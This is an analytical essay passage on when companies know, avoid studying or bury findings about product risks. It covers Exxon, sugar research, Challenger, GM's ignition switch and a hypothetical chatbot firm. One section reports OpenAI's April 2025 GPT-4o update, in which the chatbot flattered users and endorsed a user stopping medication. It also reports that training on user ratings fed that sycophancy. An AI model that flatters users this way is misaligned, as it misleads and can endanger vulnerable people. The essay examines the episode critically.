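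The objection about Mobil is serious, because if one company knows something and another denies it, neither has contradicted itself. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that they had labelled each advertorial with the company that published it, and that ExxonMobil inherited responsibility for both companies. That inheritance may matter in court, but it doesn't show that Mobil knew better when it bought the advertisements.

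Supran and Oreskes's evidence about Mobil is more persuasive. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff described the concern that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and noted that it might lead to restrictions on fuel use. In the early 1990s Mobil also funded climate research at Lamont-Doherty, partly so its scientists could learn from the experts there. In an addendum to their 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes looked separately at the years after Exxon and Mobil became one company. Of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials from 2000 to 2004 that took a position, 12 expressed doubt.

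For the addendum they also ran a much wider search that found 1,448 advertisements. Most had nothing to do with climate, which explains why the original sample was such a small share of the total. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first study. So the Greenpeace collection may have leaned slightly towards doubt, but not by enough to support the company's argument. From 2005 the advertorials mostly accepted human-caused warming, though nearly always implicitly, when discussing how to cut emissions.

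Both sides have interests in the dispute. Swarup cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an academic at Cleveland State University, and described it as done at ExxonMobil's request. Supran and Oreskes point out that the company had hired her and commissioned the review for its defence against lawsuits. They received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the 2017 study, and have given expert input to some of the cases against oil companies. None of this shows whether they classified the documents correctly. They say Swarup did not challenge their findings about any of the 187 documents.

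### People v. Exxon Mobil

ExxonMobil won the best-known trial over its statements on climate change. New York's attorney general accused it of misleading investors between 2013 and 2016 about how it planned for future climate rules. After a twelve-day trial with eighteen witnesses, Ostrager (2019), in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, ruled that the state had failed to prove its case.

The dispute concerned two kinds of carbon cost. ExxonMobil published a "proxy cost of carbon", an assumption about how all future climate policies together would reduce demand for oil and gas. In developed countries it approached $60 per ton of emissions by 2030 and $80 by 2040. Its planners separately estimated what a particular project might have to pay for its own emissions. These greenhouse gas costs were generally lower. In Alberta, Canada, for example, planners based them on the local law, which taxed only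 a percentage of emissions. The state argued that the company had led investors to believe it applied the higher figure throughout.

Judge Barry Ostrager disagreed, finding that the two numbers measured different things and that the company's reports had distinguished between them. Planners had good reason to use local rules where they knew them. A gap between an internal figure and a public one can therefore show deception only if both figures are about the same thing. The tobacco companies' statements were easier to test in this respect, since scientists and press officers were both talking about whether smoking caused disease.

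Under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, the state had to show that a statement was probably misleading and also *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the total information available. The state did not have to prove that ExxonMobil intended to deceive anyone. Ostrager found that the company's statements were not material. No investor testified that they had been misled, and the share price did not rise when the company published its two main reports on the subject in March 2014. A Wells Fargo analyst who covered the company read the reports about a year after they came out and did not recall learning anything new.

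This part of the ruling is open to some doubt. Investors had withdrawn two shareholder proposals in exchange for ExxonMobil's agreement to write the reports, so the subject clearly mattered to some investors, whatever the share price did. But Natasha Lamb, whose firm had submitted one of the proposals, testified that the company had acted in good faith and kept to the agreement.

Exxon's victory also left open whether the advertorials had misled the public about the science. Ostrager called the suit "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". Near the end of the trial, the state withdrew two other fraud claims, which would have required proof of intent. Ostrager remarked that these would have failed as well.

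Other cases are closer to the question Supran and Oreskes studied. By January 2023, dozens of American cities, counties and states had sued ExxonMobil and other companies, variously alleging deceptive marketing, misleading statements to shareholders and responsibility for climate damage. Massachusetts alleges that ExxonMobil ran "public deception campaigns" despite its long-standing scientific knowledge. These are allegations, not court findings. In 2022, the Philippines' Commission on Human Rights concluded that major fossil fuel companies, including ExxonMobil, had engaged in "willful obfuscation" of climate science, and that this might be grounds for liability.

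## Why would a company choose not to study a risk?

Much of the evidence against the tobacco companies and Exxon came from their own research. If Exxon's scientists had never worked on climate change, nobody could have accused the company of contradicting them. An executive might conclude that the safest choice is not to study a risk at all. But companies also leave many risks unstudied for more ordinary reasons.

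### Innocent reasons

Often nobody at the company has thought of the risk. A product might affect people in many ways, and staff tend to check for harms that somebody has already complained about.

A company may choose not to study a risk because there is no good way to do it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that harms such as depression and extremism probably build up over years of social media use, so an experiment in which people give up a platform for a few weeks may miss them. Researchers can hardly find anyone who has never used the popular platforms, and people who quit still live among people who use them. A company might therefore learn little from an expensive trial of this kind.

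A company may also leave a risk unstudied because money and staff time are limited. A safety team that has the money and staff for only five studies must turn down a sixth, and may be right to if the five concern deaths and the sixth concerns a mild annoyance.

Priorities are harder to judge than the other reasons, because managers set them and know which results would be welcome. Bellwick, the invented chatbot company, might rank research proposals by their value to the business. A study of loneliness might reassure customers, few of whom had asked for reassurance, or it might lead to a lawsuit. It could end up near the bottom of the list every year without anyone deciding to stay ignorant. One test is whether the managers would have given the same reason for refusing a study they expected to end well. If Bellwick said it couldn't afford a six-month study of loneliness but paid for a study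 of whether its chatbot improves exam results, money was probably not the whole reason.

### Strategic ignorance and undone science

The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies cases in which not knowing is useful, which she calls *strategic ignorance*. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) argues that ignorance can be an asset because it helps institutions deny liability when something goes wrong. Its main case is Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. McGoey suggests that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete to show who knew least about a drug's safety.

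Her term is broad. According to the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), an article about her later book, she thinks some people exploit ignorance by keeping inconvenient truths from coming out, and others by refusing to ask the right questions. Keeping a truth from coming out usually means someone has already found it, as the tobacco companies had, so only the refusal to ask explains why a study doesn't exist.

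A company that refuses to ask must have some idea of what the answer would be, or it would gain nothing by refusing. So strategic ignorance requires at least a suspicion, which a company that never thought of the question doesn't have. (Lawyers have a related idea, wilful blindness, for people who deliberately avoid confirming what they suspect.)

*Undone Science*, by Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, looks at the same gaps from outside the company. The term refers to research that campaigners or other civil society groups think worth doing but that others have left unfunded, unfinished or ignored. The paper describes a "systematic nonproduction of knowledge" that involves governments and social movements as well as industry. Hess, one of the co-authors, applied the idea to campaigns that try to change whole industries in a later book, also called *Undone Science*.

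Research can go undone without anyone deliberately avoiding it. People who live near a factory, for example, may want to know about a chemical that nobody would profit from testing. A company may also deliberately avoid a question that no outsider has thought to raise, in which case no campaigner will notice that the research is missing.

### What a company can gain by not looking

Suppose Bellwick expects to earn $100 million from a new feature. There is a 20% chance that the feature is hazardous, and a study costing $2 million would show whether it is. If Bellwick sells a hazardous feature, there is a 50% chance that outsiders discover the hazard. If they do, Bellwick pays damages of $150 million if it did not know about the hazard and $400 million if it did, because courts can punish a company for knowingly selling something dangerous.

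| What Bellwick does | Calculation | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sells without studying | 100 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 150) | 85 |
| Studies, and withdraws the feature if it is hazardous | (0.8 × 100) − 2 | 78 |
| Studies, and sells the feature regardless | 100 − 2 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 400) | 58 |

Bellwick does best by not studying the risk, because once it learns of a hazard, it has to either give up the sales or risk the higher damages. The price of the study hardly matters, since even a free one would raise the middle figure only to 80.

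A stronger suspicion increases the temptation not to find out. If early survey results raise the chance of a hazard to 0.5, Bellwick gets 62.5 by stopping the study and selling the feature, and 48 by finishing the study and withdrawing the feature if it proves hazardous. The advantage of not knowing roughly doubles, from 7 to 14.5. Bellwick therefore has a motive to abandon a study when the results start to look worrying, provided that courts would still treat it as ignorant of the hazard.

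If courts punished a failure to test as severely as they punish knowledge, selling without studying would yield 100 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 400) = 60. Bellwick would then do best to run the study and withdraw the feature if it is hazardous, which yields 78. Any damages above 220 for failing to test would be enough to make this the best choice.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general theory in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He compared *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, with *negligence*, under which it pays only if it was careless. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises his results. Strict liability leads companies to do the right amount of research, but under negligence the outcome depends on details such as whether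 courts consider the company's decision to inform itself or only the care it took.

In Bellwick's case, strict liability works only if someone traces the harm to the product. Suppose a hazardous feature does 150 of harm and Bellwick must pay that amount whether or not it knew of the hazard. If outsiders discover every hazard, not studying yields 70, so the study is worthwhile. If they discover only half, not studying yields 85 again, and the study is not worthwhile. This limit is serious for a harm like loneliness, which is much harder to trace to a product than a burn from a faulty kettle.

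Insurance can also give a company a financial reason not to study a risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that a company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk, while one that finds out may learn that it faces much higher costs. Insurers can partly offset this incentive by raising premiums for customers with bad records.

The Bellwick example leaves out a lot. It counts users' suffering only as damages that the company may have to pay. It assumes that the study is never wrong, that a good result attracts no customers, and that no employee leaks a bad result or resigns over it. It also assumes that Bellwick knows all the odds, which means the company has already thought about the risk. The example therefore can't explain why another company never did.

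The most important omission from this example is probably the option to repair the feature. If a repair cost 20, Bellwick would get 94 by studying the feature and repairing it when necessary, more than it would get by not looking. Any repair costing less than 65 would make the study worthwhile. So companies have a good reason to look for faults they can fix cheaply. They have the most to gain from ignorance when the harm comes from the thing customers pay for, like the nicotine in cigarettes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a similar point about asbestos, where no remedy would have preserved the companies' profits.

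### Missing data on chemicals

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for basic safety data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reports that for 43% of the chemicals, the agency found no publicly available data on any of six basic topics, including poisoning, genetic damage and harm to reproduction. Only 7% had data on all six.

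Companies had tested the chemicals more than a reader could tell from those figures. The EPA asked companies to volunteer their existing data, and warned that it might order tests on chemicals that nobody came forward for. By 2004 companies had reported about 11,600 existing studies, and more than 6,800 of them (59%) had not been public when the programme began. The EPA concluded that many companies had made significant efforts to evaluate their chemicals' hazards but often hadn't released the data.

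So a large part of the missing research existed, but it is unclear how much of it companies had deliberately hidden. The EPA's figures don't show how many of the unpublished studies found any harm, and few companies would bother to publish a dull test of a solvent. The figures also don't show that companies had tested everything. The companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the chemicals' endpoints (the separate topics on which the programme wanted data), but this was partly because they could estimate one chemical's effects from data on similar ones. For 330 eligible chemicals, no company had volunteered. *High Hopes, Low Marks*, a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, which had helped to launch the programme, said that the programme was still far from keeping its promises more than a year and a half after it should have finished.

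The law at the time also gave companies little reason to fill the gaps, because a company that had never tested its chemical could wait for the EPA to act. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that the law generally left the EPA to obtain data on existing chemicals, which was expensive and slow.

### Project 259

The sugar industry's Project 259 is an example of an abandoned study. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) reconstructed it from internal industry documents in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, began paying W.F.R. Pover at the University of Birmingham in England to study how gut bacteria affect rats' response to sugar and starch. It paid him $29,304 over 27 months.

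In an early experiment, the urine of sugar-fed rats unexpectedly contained less of an inhibitor of the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on an ordinary, starchy diet. Other researchers had already associated high levels of this enzyme with bladder cancer. In a 1969 report, the foundation called the result one of the first demonstrations of a biological difference between sugar-fed and starch-fed rats, but did not discuss what it might mean.

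For the main experiment, Pover used rats raised without gut bacteria. In August 1970 he reported that those on a sugary diet had much lower levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, than those on the ordinary diet. He needed another twelve weeks of funding to give the same rats bacteria and feed them sugar again. If their triglycerides then rose, he would have strong evidence that bacteria played a part in sugar's effect on blood fats. In September John Hickson, the foundation's vice president of research, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil", and the foundation didn't extend the money. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results.

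They argue that the foundation probably expected this to stop Pover from finishing and publishing. The Sugar Association (2017), the industry's American trade group, called their article a collection of speculations and assumptions, and said that known critics of the industry had funded it. The association said its archives showed the study ended because it was late, over budget and caught up in a reorganisation of the foundation. It added that a plan for the British Nutrition Foundation to take over the funding fell through, for reasons the association doesn't know.

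The evidence supports some of this. Kearns and colleagues themselves report that Pover's equipment arrived late and Hickson's assessment took place during the reorganisation. The foundation also kept paying for more than a year after its representatives heard about the enzyme result, which would be odd if the result had alarmed them.

On the other hand, twelve weeks was a short extension to a project that had already run for 27 months, and the foundation knew that Pover had not found another funder. The industry also had reason to worry about rat studies. In October 1969 the Food and Drug Administration had removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, from its list of safe ingredients because rats on high doses developed bladder tumours. The foundation had already secretly paid for a review, published in 1967, that discounted evidence linking sugar to heart disease.

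Kearns and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they quote no document in which anyone gives the results as the reason for stopping. Hickson might have written "nil" because he thought the project was useless or because it was unwelcome. Whatever his motive, the foundation withheld some of Project 259's findings as well as abandoning the study. It was still summarising the triglyceride results in an internal report in 1974. The results were preliminary and don't show that sugar causes cancer in people, or even in rats.

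### Does exposing research discourage it?

If courts and journalists punish companies for what their own researchers find, companies may do less research, and the public may know less as a result. A company that found harm would face a scandal, while a competitor that never looked would avoid one. One Reynolds scientist suspected that the company had closed its animal laboratory for fear of a subpoena, and Meta employees have alleged that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect certain sensitive data.

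Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how this could happen. In their model, each company can pay to find out how harmful its product is, and buyers know only what companies choose or are obliged to reveal. When disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Buyers become wary of silence, but they can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never looked. They therefore expect a silent company's product to do this much harm:

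expected harm = q × (average harm of all products) + (1 − q) × (average harm of products with hidden results)

Suppose 60% of silent companies never studied the risk, the average product does 20 units of harm, and products with hidden results do 60. Buyers then expect a silent company's product to do 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 units of harm. They underestimate the harm from a product with a hidden result of 60 and probably overestimate it for one that was never studied. Both effects make research attractive, because a company can advertise a good result and partly escape the consequences of a bad one by hiding it.

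A law that forces companies to disclose whatever they find removes both advantages. Companies can no longer hide bad results, and silence now means only that a company did no research, so buyers go back to expecting 20. As a result, fewer companies pay for research. Polinsky and Shavell write that disclosure duties would be "self-defeating" if this effect were strong enough, because companies would have little to disclose.

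They conclude that either rule could be better for society. In their model, the extra research under voluntary disclosure benefits the public only by producing more good news, which encourages people to buy products that are safer than they had feared. Companies still keep the bad results to themselves, so critics of exposure can't use the model to argue that companies would reveal more harms if everyone left them alone.

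A better argument for the objection is that research a company never publishes may still lead it to make its product safer. Polinsky and Shavell leave this out, since companies in their model can't use a finding to improve the product. If fear of exposure keeps Bellwick from doing a study that would have led to a cheap repair, its users are worse off. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a study nobody dared to propose leaves no record.

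One answer is strict liability, which makes companies pay for harm regardless of what they knew. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter under strict liability, because buyers know they will be compensated and companies still want to know what their products will cost them. A company may even gain by disclosing a danger if customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals. But strict liability fails when nobody can trace the harm, as in Bellwick's example.

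Technology companies already hold much of the relevant data, so they may also find it harder to stay ignorant of a risk. They can still leave the data unanalysed or tell staff to write less down.

The most direct answer is to penalise companies for failing to study risks, as in the version of the example where Bellwick's profit from ignorance fell to 60, or to require particular tests. The objection is a good one against a system that punishes companies only for what they know, but much weaker against one that also requires them to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure duties would not harm research if the government could perfectly control how much research companies did. In practice, regulators can require only the tests they think of. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier.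 Mattress makers had to test whether their products resisted fire, but not whether the smoke was poisonous.

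## When is a buried finding a decision, and when is it an organisational failure?

A clear result may never reach anyone who could act on it because a manager blocked it, which is suppression, or because nobody passed it between two departments that rarely talk, which is organisational silence. In both cases, the chief executive can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody told her.

### Five steps

For a company to warn people about a risk, data about the risk have to exist, someone has to notice what they show, someone has to write it up, a decision-maker has to hear about it, and the company has to speak publicly. Any of these steps can fail, by accident or because somebody wants it to. The table shows how this might happen at Bellwick, the invented chatbot company whose heaviest users may be getting lonelier.

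| Step | How it fails by accident | How it fails on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data exist | The logs record how long people chat but not how they feel | A lawyer strikes the question about loneliness from a survey |
| Someone notices | One analyst sees the heavy use, and another sees the sad messages | A manager moves a curious analyst to another project |
| Someone writes it up | The psychologist mentions it at lunch and means to write a memo after the launch | Her manager tells her not to put it in writing |
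| A decision-maker hears | Three rounds of summary turn "lonelier" into "mixed results" | Someone deletes the slide before the board meeting |
| The company speaks | The press office reuses an old statement | The chief executive reads the report and approves a denial |

Findings that are buried early leave the least evidence. A court can find a report that a chief executive read and then denied, but if a manager quietly told a researcher not to write one, the court may find only a gap in the files, which could have many causes. Tobacco is the clear case of intent largely because the companies' findings reached executives, who then contradicted them in public.

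Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. A team leader who rewrites "lonelier" as "mixed results" may just want to avoid an unpleasant meeting. She has changed the message on purpose but has no plan to deceive the public, and her boss may never learn there was anything to ask about.

### Why bad news travels badly

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) tries to explain why employees throughout an organisation keep problems to themselves. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper, traces the habit to managers. Many managers fear criticism, especially from people below them, and some also believe that staff are self-interested, that the people at the top know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. These managers therefore seldom ask for bad news and tend to doubt the people who bring it.

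Employees notice what happens to colleagues who object, and they talk about it. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that she was passed over because she objected, whether or not that is true. Soon even people nobody has threatened stop speaking up, and managers mistake their silence for agreement.

This is mostly a theory, and the evidence for how common such silence is looks modest. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarises a follow-up study based on interviews with 40 full-time employees. About 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work, but a single occasion was enough to count, and most people who have held a job for a few years could probably think of one.

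The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified another obstacle, *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from learning or understanding what their colleagues know, even if everyone is willing to talk. She developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded during its ascent in January 1986 with seven people aboard, after rubber seals in one of its boosters failed. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of her book, describes knowledge scattered among separate, often secretive groups at NASA, and a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results.

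The engineers' warning did reach the managers. On the night before the launch, 34 people in three places held a conference call about the forecast of freezing weather, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. But the engineers didn't have enough data about the cold to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had seen O-ring trouble before, but engineers had applied fixes, the shuttle had kept coming back, and the agency had come to accept the problem as a tolerable risk.

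Vaughan therefore rejected the usual story that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. If she is right, an executive can receive a warning without understanding it, so a memo in someone's inbox is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. But her explanation can also excuse too much. Even within a culture, individual people dismiss test results, and it is fair to ask who they were and what they thought the results meant.

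### What can a company know?

American law usually treats a company as knowing whatever any employee learns in the course of the job. The *collective-knowledge doctrine* goes further by combining what different employees know.

In the best-known case, the Bank of New England failed to report large cash withdrawals. The law required banks to report any above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a regular customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

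In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another knew a second part, and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. Bownes (1987) upheld the instruction on appeal, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge into compartments and can't plead innocence on the grounds that no single person understood the whole.

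The bank's objection still seems serious to me. If nobody knew all the facts, nobody had the chance to do the right thing. The court answered that the crime also required wilfulness. The jury had to find either that an employee deliberately failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. So prosecutors could combine what different employees knew, but they still had to prove something worse than confusion. The judges who heard the tobacco companies' appeal doubted that intent could be combined in a similar way.

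The doctrine was also easy to apply in this case because individual employees apparently did know. A former teller testified that a head teller had realised the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Even so, the head teller, a colleague charged with her, and McDonough were all acquitted, and only the bank was convicted.

The doctrine gives companies a legal reason to connect their departments, since otherwise they could gain by keeping them apart. But "the company knew" can badly mislead a reader about what happened if it is true only when the knowledge of different employees is combined.

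The usual test for wilful blindness comes from the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute about a deep fryer. The manufacturer Pentalpha had copied everything but the cosmetic features of SEB's fryer, working from an overseas model that was unlikely to carry US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it could sell its version, but didn't tell the lawyer that it was a copy. The court could think of no reason for this omission except to let Pentalpha deny knowledge later.

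Under the test, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The justices rejected a looser version that would have covered deliberate indifference to a known risk. A person who merely knows of a substantial, unjustified risk is *reckless*, and one who should have known but didn't is *negligent*.

Most unstudied risks would fail this test. When Bellwick's managers turn down a study because money is short, they aren't acting to avoid the truth. Even managers who refuse because they fear the answer may not think a hazard is probable enough. The 20% chance in the earlier example of Bellwick's new feature is well short of a high probability. The managers would be in more trouble if they had seen worrying survey results, thought the psychologist was almost certainly right, and cancelled the survey so that nobody could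 confirm it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented even from this narrow rule. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, since someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, because their reasons for not looking may matter. Both points seem right, but neither makes deliberate ignorance innocent. They are reasons to distinguish it from knowledge, and for legislators to say when they want to punish it.

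### General Motors' ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars, eventually more than 2 million of them, because the ignition key turned too easily. A driver could switch off the engine by bumping the key with a knee, which cut the power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped an airbag from inflating. Gardner Web's *GM to Pay $900 Million to Settle Criminal Probe* gives a figure of at least 124.

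GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people, and he presented the results to the company's directors in May 2014. In July, he told the Senate that different people at GM had known different parts of the answer for years (Valukas, 2014, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*).

The engineer in charge of the switch knew it was too weak. GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres, and the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that an early version fell short. He wrote that he was tired of "the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. The people who investigated the crashes did not learn of this until 2013.

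Other engineers looked into complaints of stalling in 2004 and 2005. They knew the key could slip, but Valukas found they did not understand that the airbags would then fail. They treated the stalling as an inconvenience, discussed whether a repair was worth the cost, and rejected a simple change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

Yet some employees had understood since 2001 that turning off the ignition would disable the airbags, according to a statement of facts that GM admitted (U.S. Department of Justice, 2015). After two teenagers died in a crash in Wisconsin, a police officer wrote in February 2007 that the ignition switch seemed to have been in the wrong position and had kept the airbags from deploying. GM had an electronic copy of his report in its files that year, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014, according to MPR News'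 *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

GM's situation was almost exactly the one in the Bank of New England instruction. Between them, GM's employees knew by 2007 that the switch was weak, that the key slipped, and that the airbags then failed. GM even had a committee of engineers from different vehicle systems that was meant to recognise when a fault in one part affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*).

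That account is too kind to GM in one respect. Even if the engineers didn't think about airbags, a driver who loses power steering and brakes on a motorway is already in danger. One manager working on the Cobalt, the model with the most complaints, raised this objection at the time but lost the argument. In *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, accused Valukas of doing "damage control" by treating the problem as only an airbag defect. In March 2010, GM itself recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault that cut only the power steering.

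Valukas also had ties to GM. He chaired Jenner & Block, one of the company's law firms, and later represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, called his report substantial but "not necessarily authoritative", because he had finished it in two and a half months. But many of his findings were damaging to his client, and the facts GM later admitted support the sequence of events he described.

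By the spring of 2012, scattered information was no longer GM's main problem. In March, engineers visited a salvage yard and noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. They bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop to measure the force, and one of the engineers found the old complaints. By late May they had repeated the tests with better equipment. GM's safety director and a lawyer responsible for safety knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

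The law gave GM five working days after identifying a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but GM took about twenty months. Staff kept the matter outside the normal recall process because they wanted a repair ready and an answer to every question first. A 23-year-old man died in June 2013 when his Cobalt left the road and the airbag failed. Meanwhile, GM had not told its dealers about the problem, and they sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch under GM safety certificates.

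DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* recounts that when Valukas delivered his report in 2014, GM emphasised that he had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged the company with a scheme to conceal, and in 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA and had misled customers. It forfeited $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after three years if it kept to the settlement.

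The two accounts are easier to reconcile when we ask who knew. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that top executives, including the chief executive Mary Barra, knew few details of the defect. An article on JD Supra points out that GM's most senior product litigation lawyer had not told the general counsel about the run of fatal cases. So in 2012 and 2013, some GM staff were withholding a finding from the regulator while their own superiors heard little about it. Withholding the finding from the regulator was suppression, but the failure to tell superiors looks more like organisational silence. Even so, an executive who never heard about deaths on this scale had reason to wonder what else staff weren't telling her.

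### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is harder to classify because nearly all the evidence comes from the company. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

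OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 2 May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During part of a model's training, OpenAI scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. People can prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that adding the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

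Before release, OpenAI tested the model on maths, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Expert staff talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

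Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and good results from its evaluations and users. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

On OpenAI's account, the company knew sycophancy was a risk, had no test for it, and overruled a vague warning that had reached the people deciding on the launch. This was neither silence nor suppression, since the warning was passed on and nobody had completed a finding that the model was sycophantic. The collective-knowledge doctrine wouldn't help much here, because everything OpenAI says its staff knew adds up to a good reason to test for sycophancy, but not to knowledge that the update had made it worse. The account also doesn't show wilful blindness, since it describes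 no step to avoid finding out.

The missing test is still hard to excuse. A 2023 Anthropic study had shown that systems trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written flattery over correct answers, so a company about to give users' ratings more influence had an obvious reason to test for flattery.

OpenAI was fairly open afterwards. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second post, it disclosed the testers' doubts, which outsiders were unlikely to discover and which people suing the company have since relied on. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance and that its release notes had said too little. But it didn't say in the post how many testers objected, what they wrote, or who made the decision, and the description of their warnings as "subjective" is the company's own.

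According to the Georgetown brief, the Financial Times had reported two weeks before the launch that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. That makes a rushed decision more plausible, but longer testing would also have missed sycophancy if no test measured it. One employee later said the update had launched with standing instructions that had unintended effects, and another said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. The brief also describes a New York Times investigation of users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, but does not link those cases to the April update.

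In July 2025 the brief still listed who had approved the launch and what internal reports existed as open questions. Those records could change the verdict. If a tester wrote that the model was telling unwell people what they wanted to hear, and a manager summarised this as a concern about tone, then the manager weakened a warning that was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests.

### Signs of intent

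An instruction is good evidence that somebody made a decision, especially if it departs from normal practice. In April 2006 the GM engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one for new cars but, contrary to GM's practice, directed that it keep the old part number. Investigators later spent years wondering why an apparently identical switch failed only in older cars.

Even this instruction shows only that he meant the number to stay the same, not why. He denied making any such change when an investigator asked in 2012, and again under oath in April 2013. The next day he took two switches apart, saw the difference and, by his later account, realised that he must have ordered the change. He may have been lying in 2012, or he may have forgotten.

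A changed draft can reveal more, because the change shows what someone wanted readers to miss. GM told its dealers in February 2005 that the key problem could cause "stalls". A later bulletin that year left the word out, so a dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. GM admitted that a senior manager had kept the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would use it. Few companies admit a motive this plainly. But he apparently did not realise at the time that the airbags were involved, so he hid the problem from the regulator without knowing how dangerous it was.

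The strongest sign of a decision is a statement that contradicts the finding, made by someone who had been told about it. In June 2005 GM told a newspaper that it did not believe the slipping key was a safety issue. Two safety executives had test-driven a Cobalt and found that a knee could turn it off, so this was poor judgement, but they may have believed it. An honest mistake was much less likely by October 2012. That May, the safety director had attended a meeting where an engineer identified the switch as the cause of the airbag failures. In October, the same director was among the staff who assured NHTSA that GM handled safety problems promptly through a set process, which the switch problem had not entered.

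Managers can also benefit from suppression without leaving any of these signs. Some GM employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. The investigators never found such an order, and the belief had passed between employees for years. A few employees also suggested that they feared retaliation, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out.

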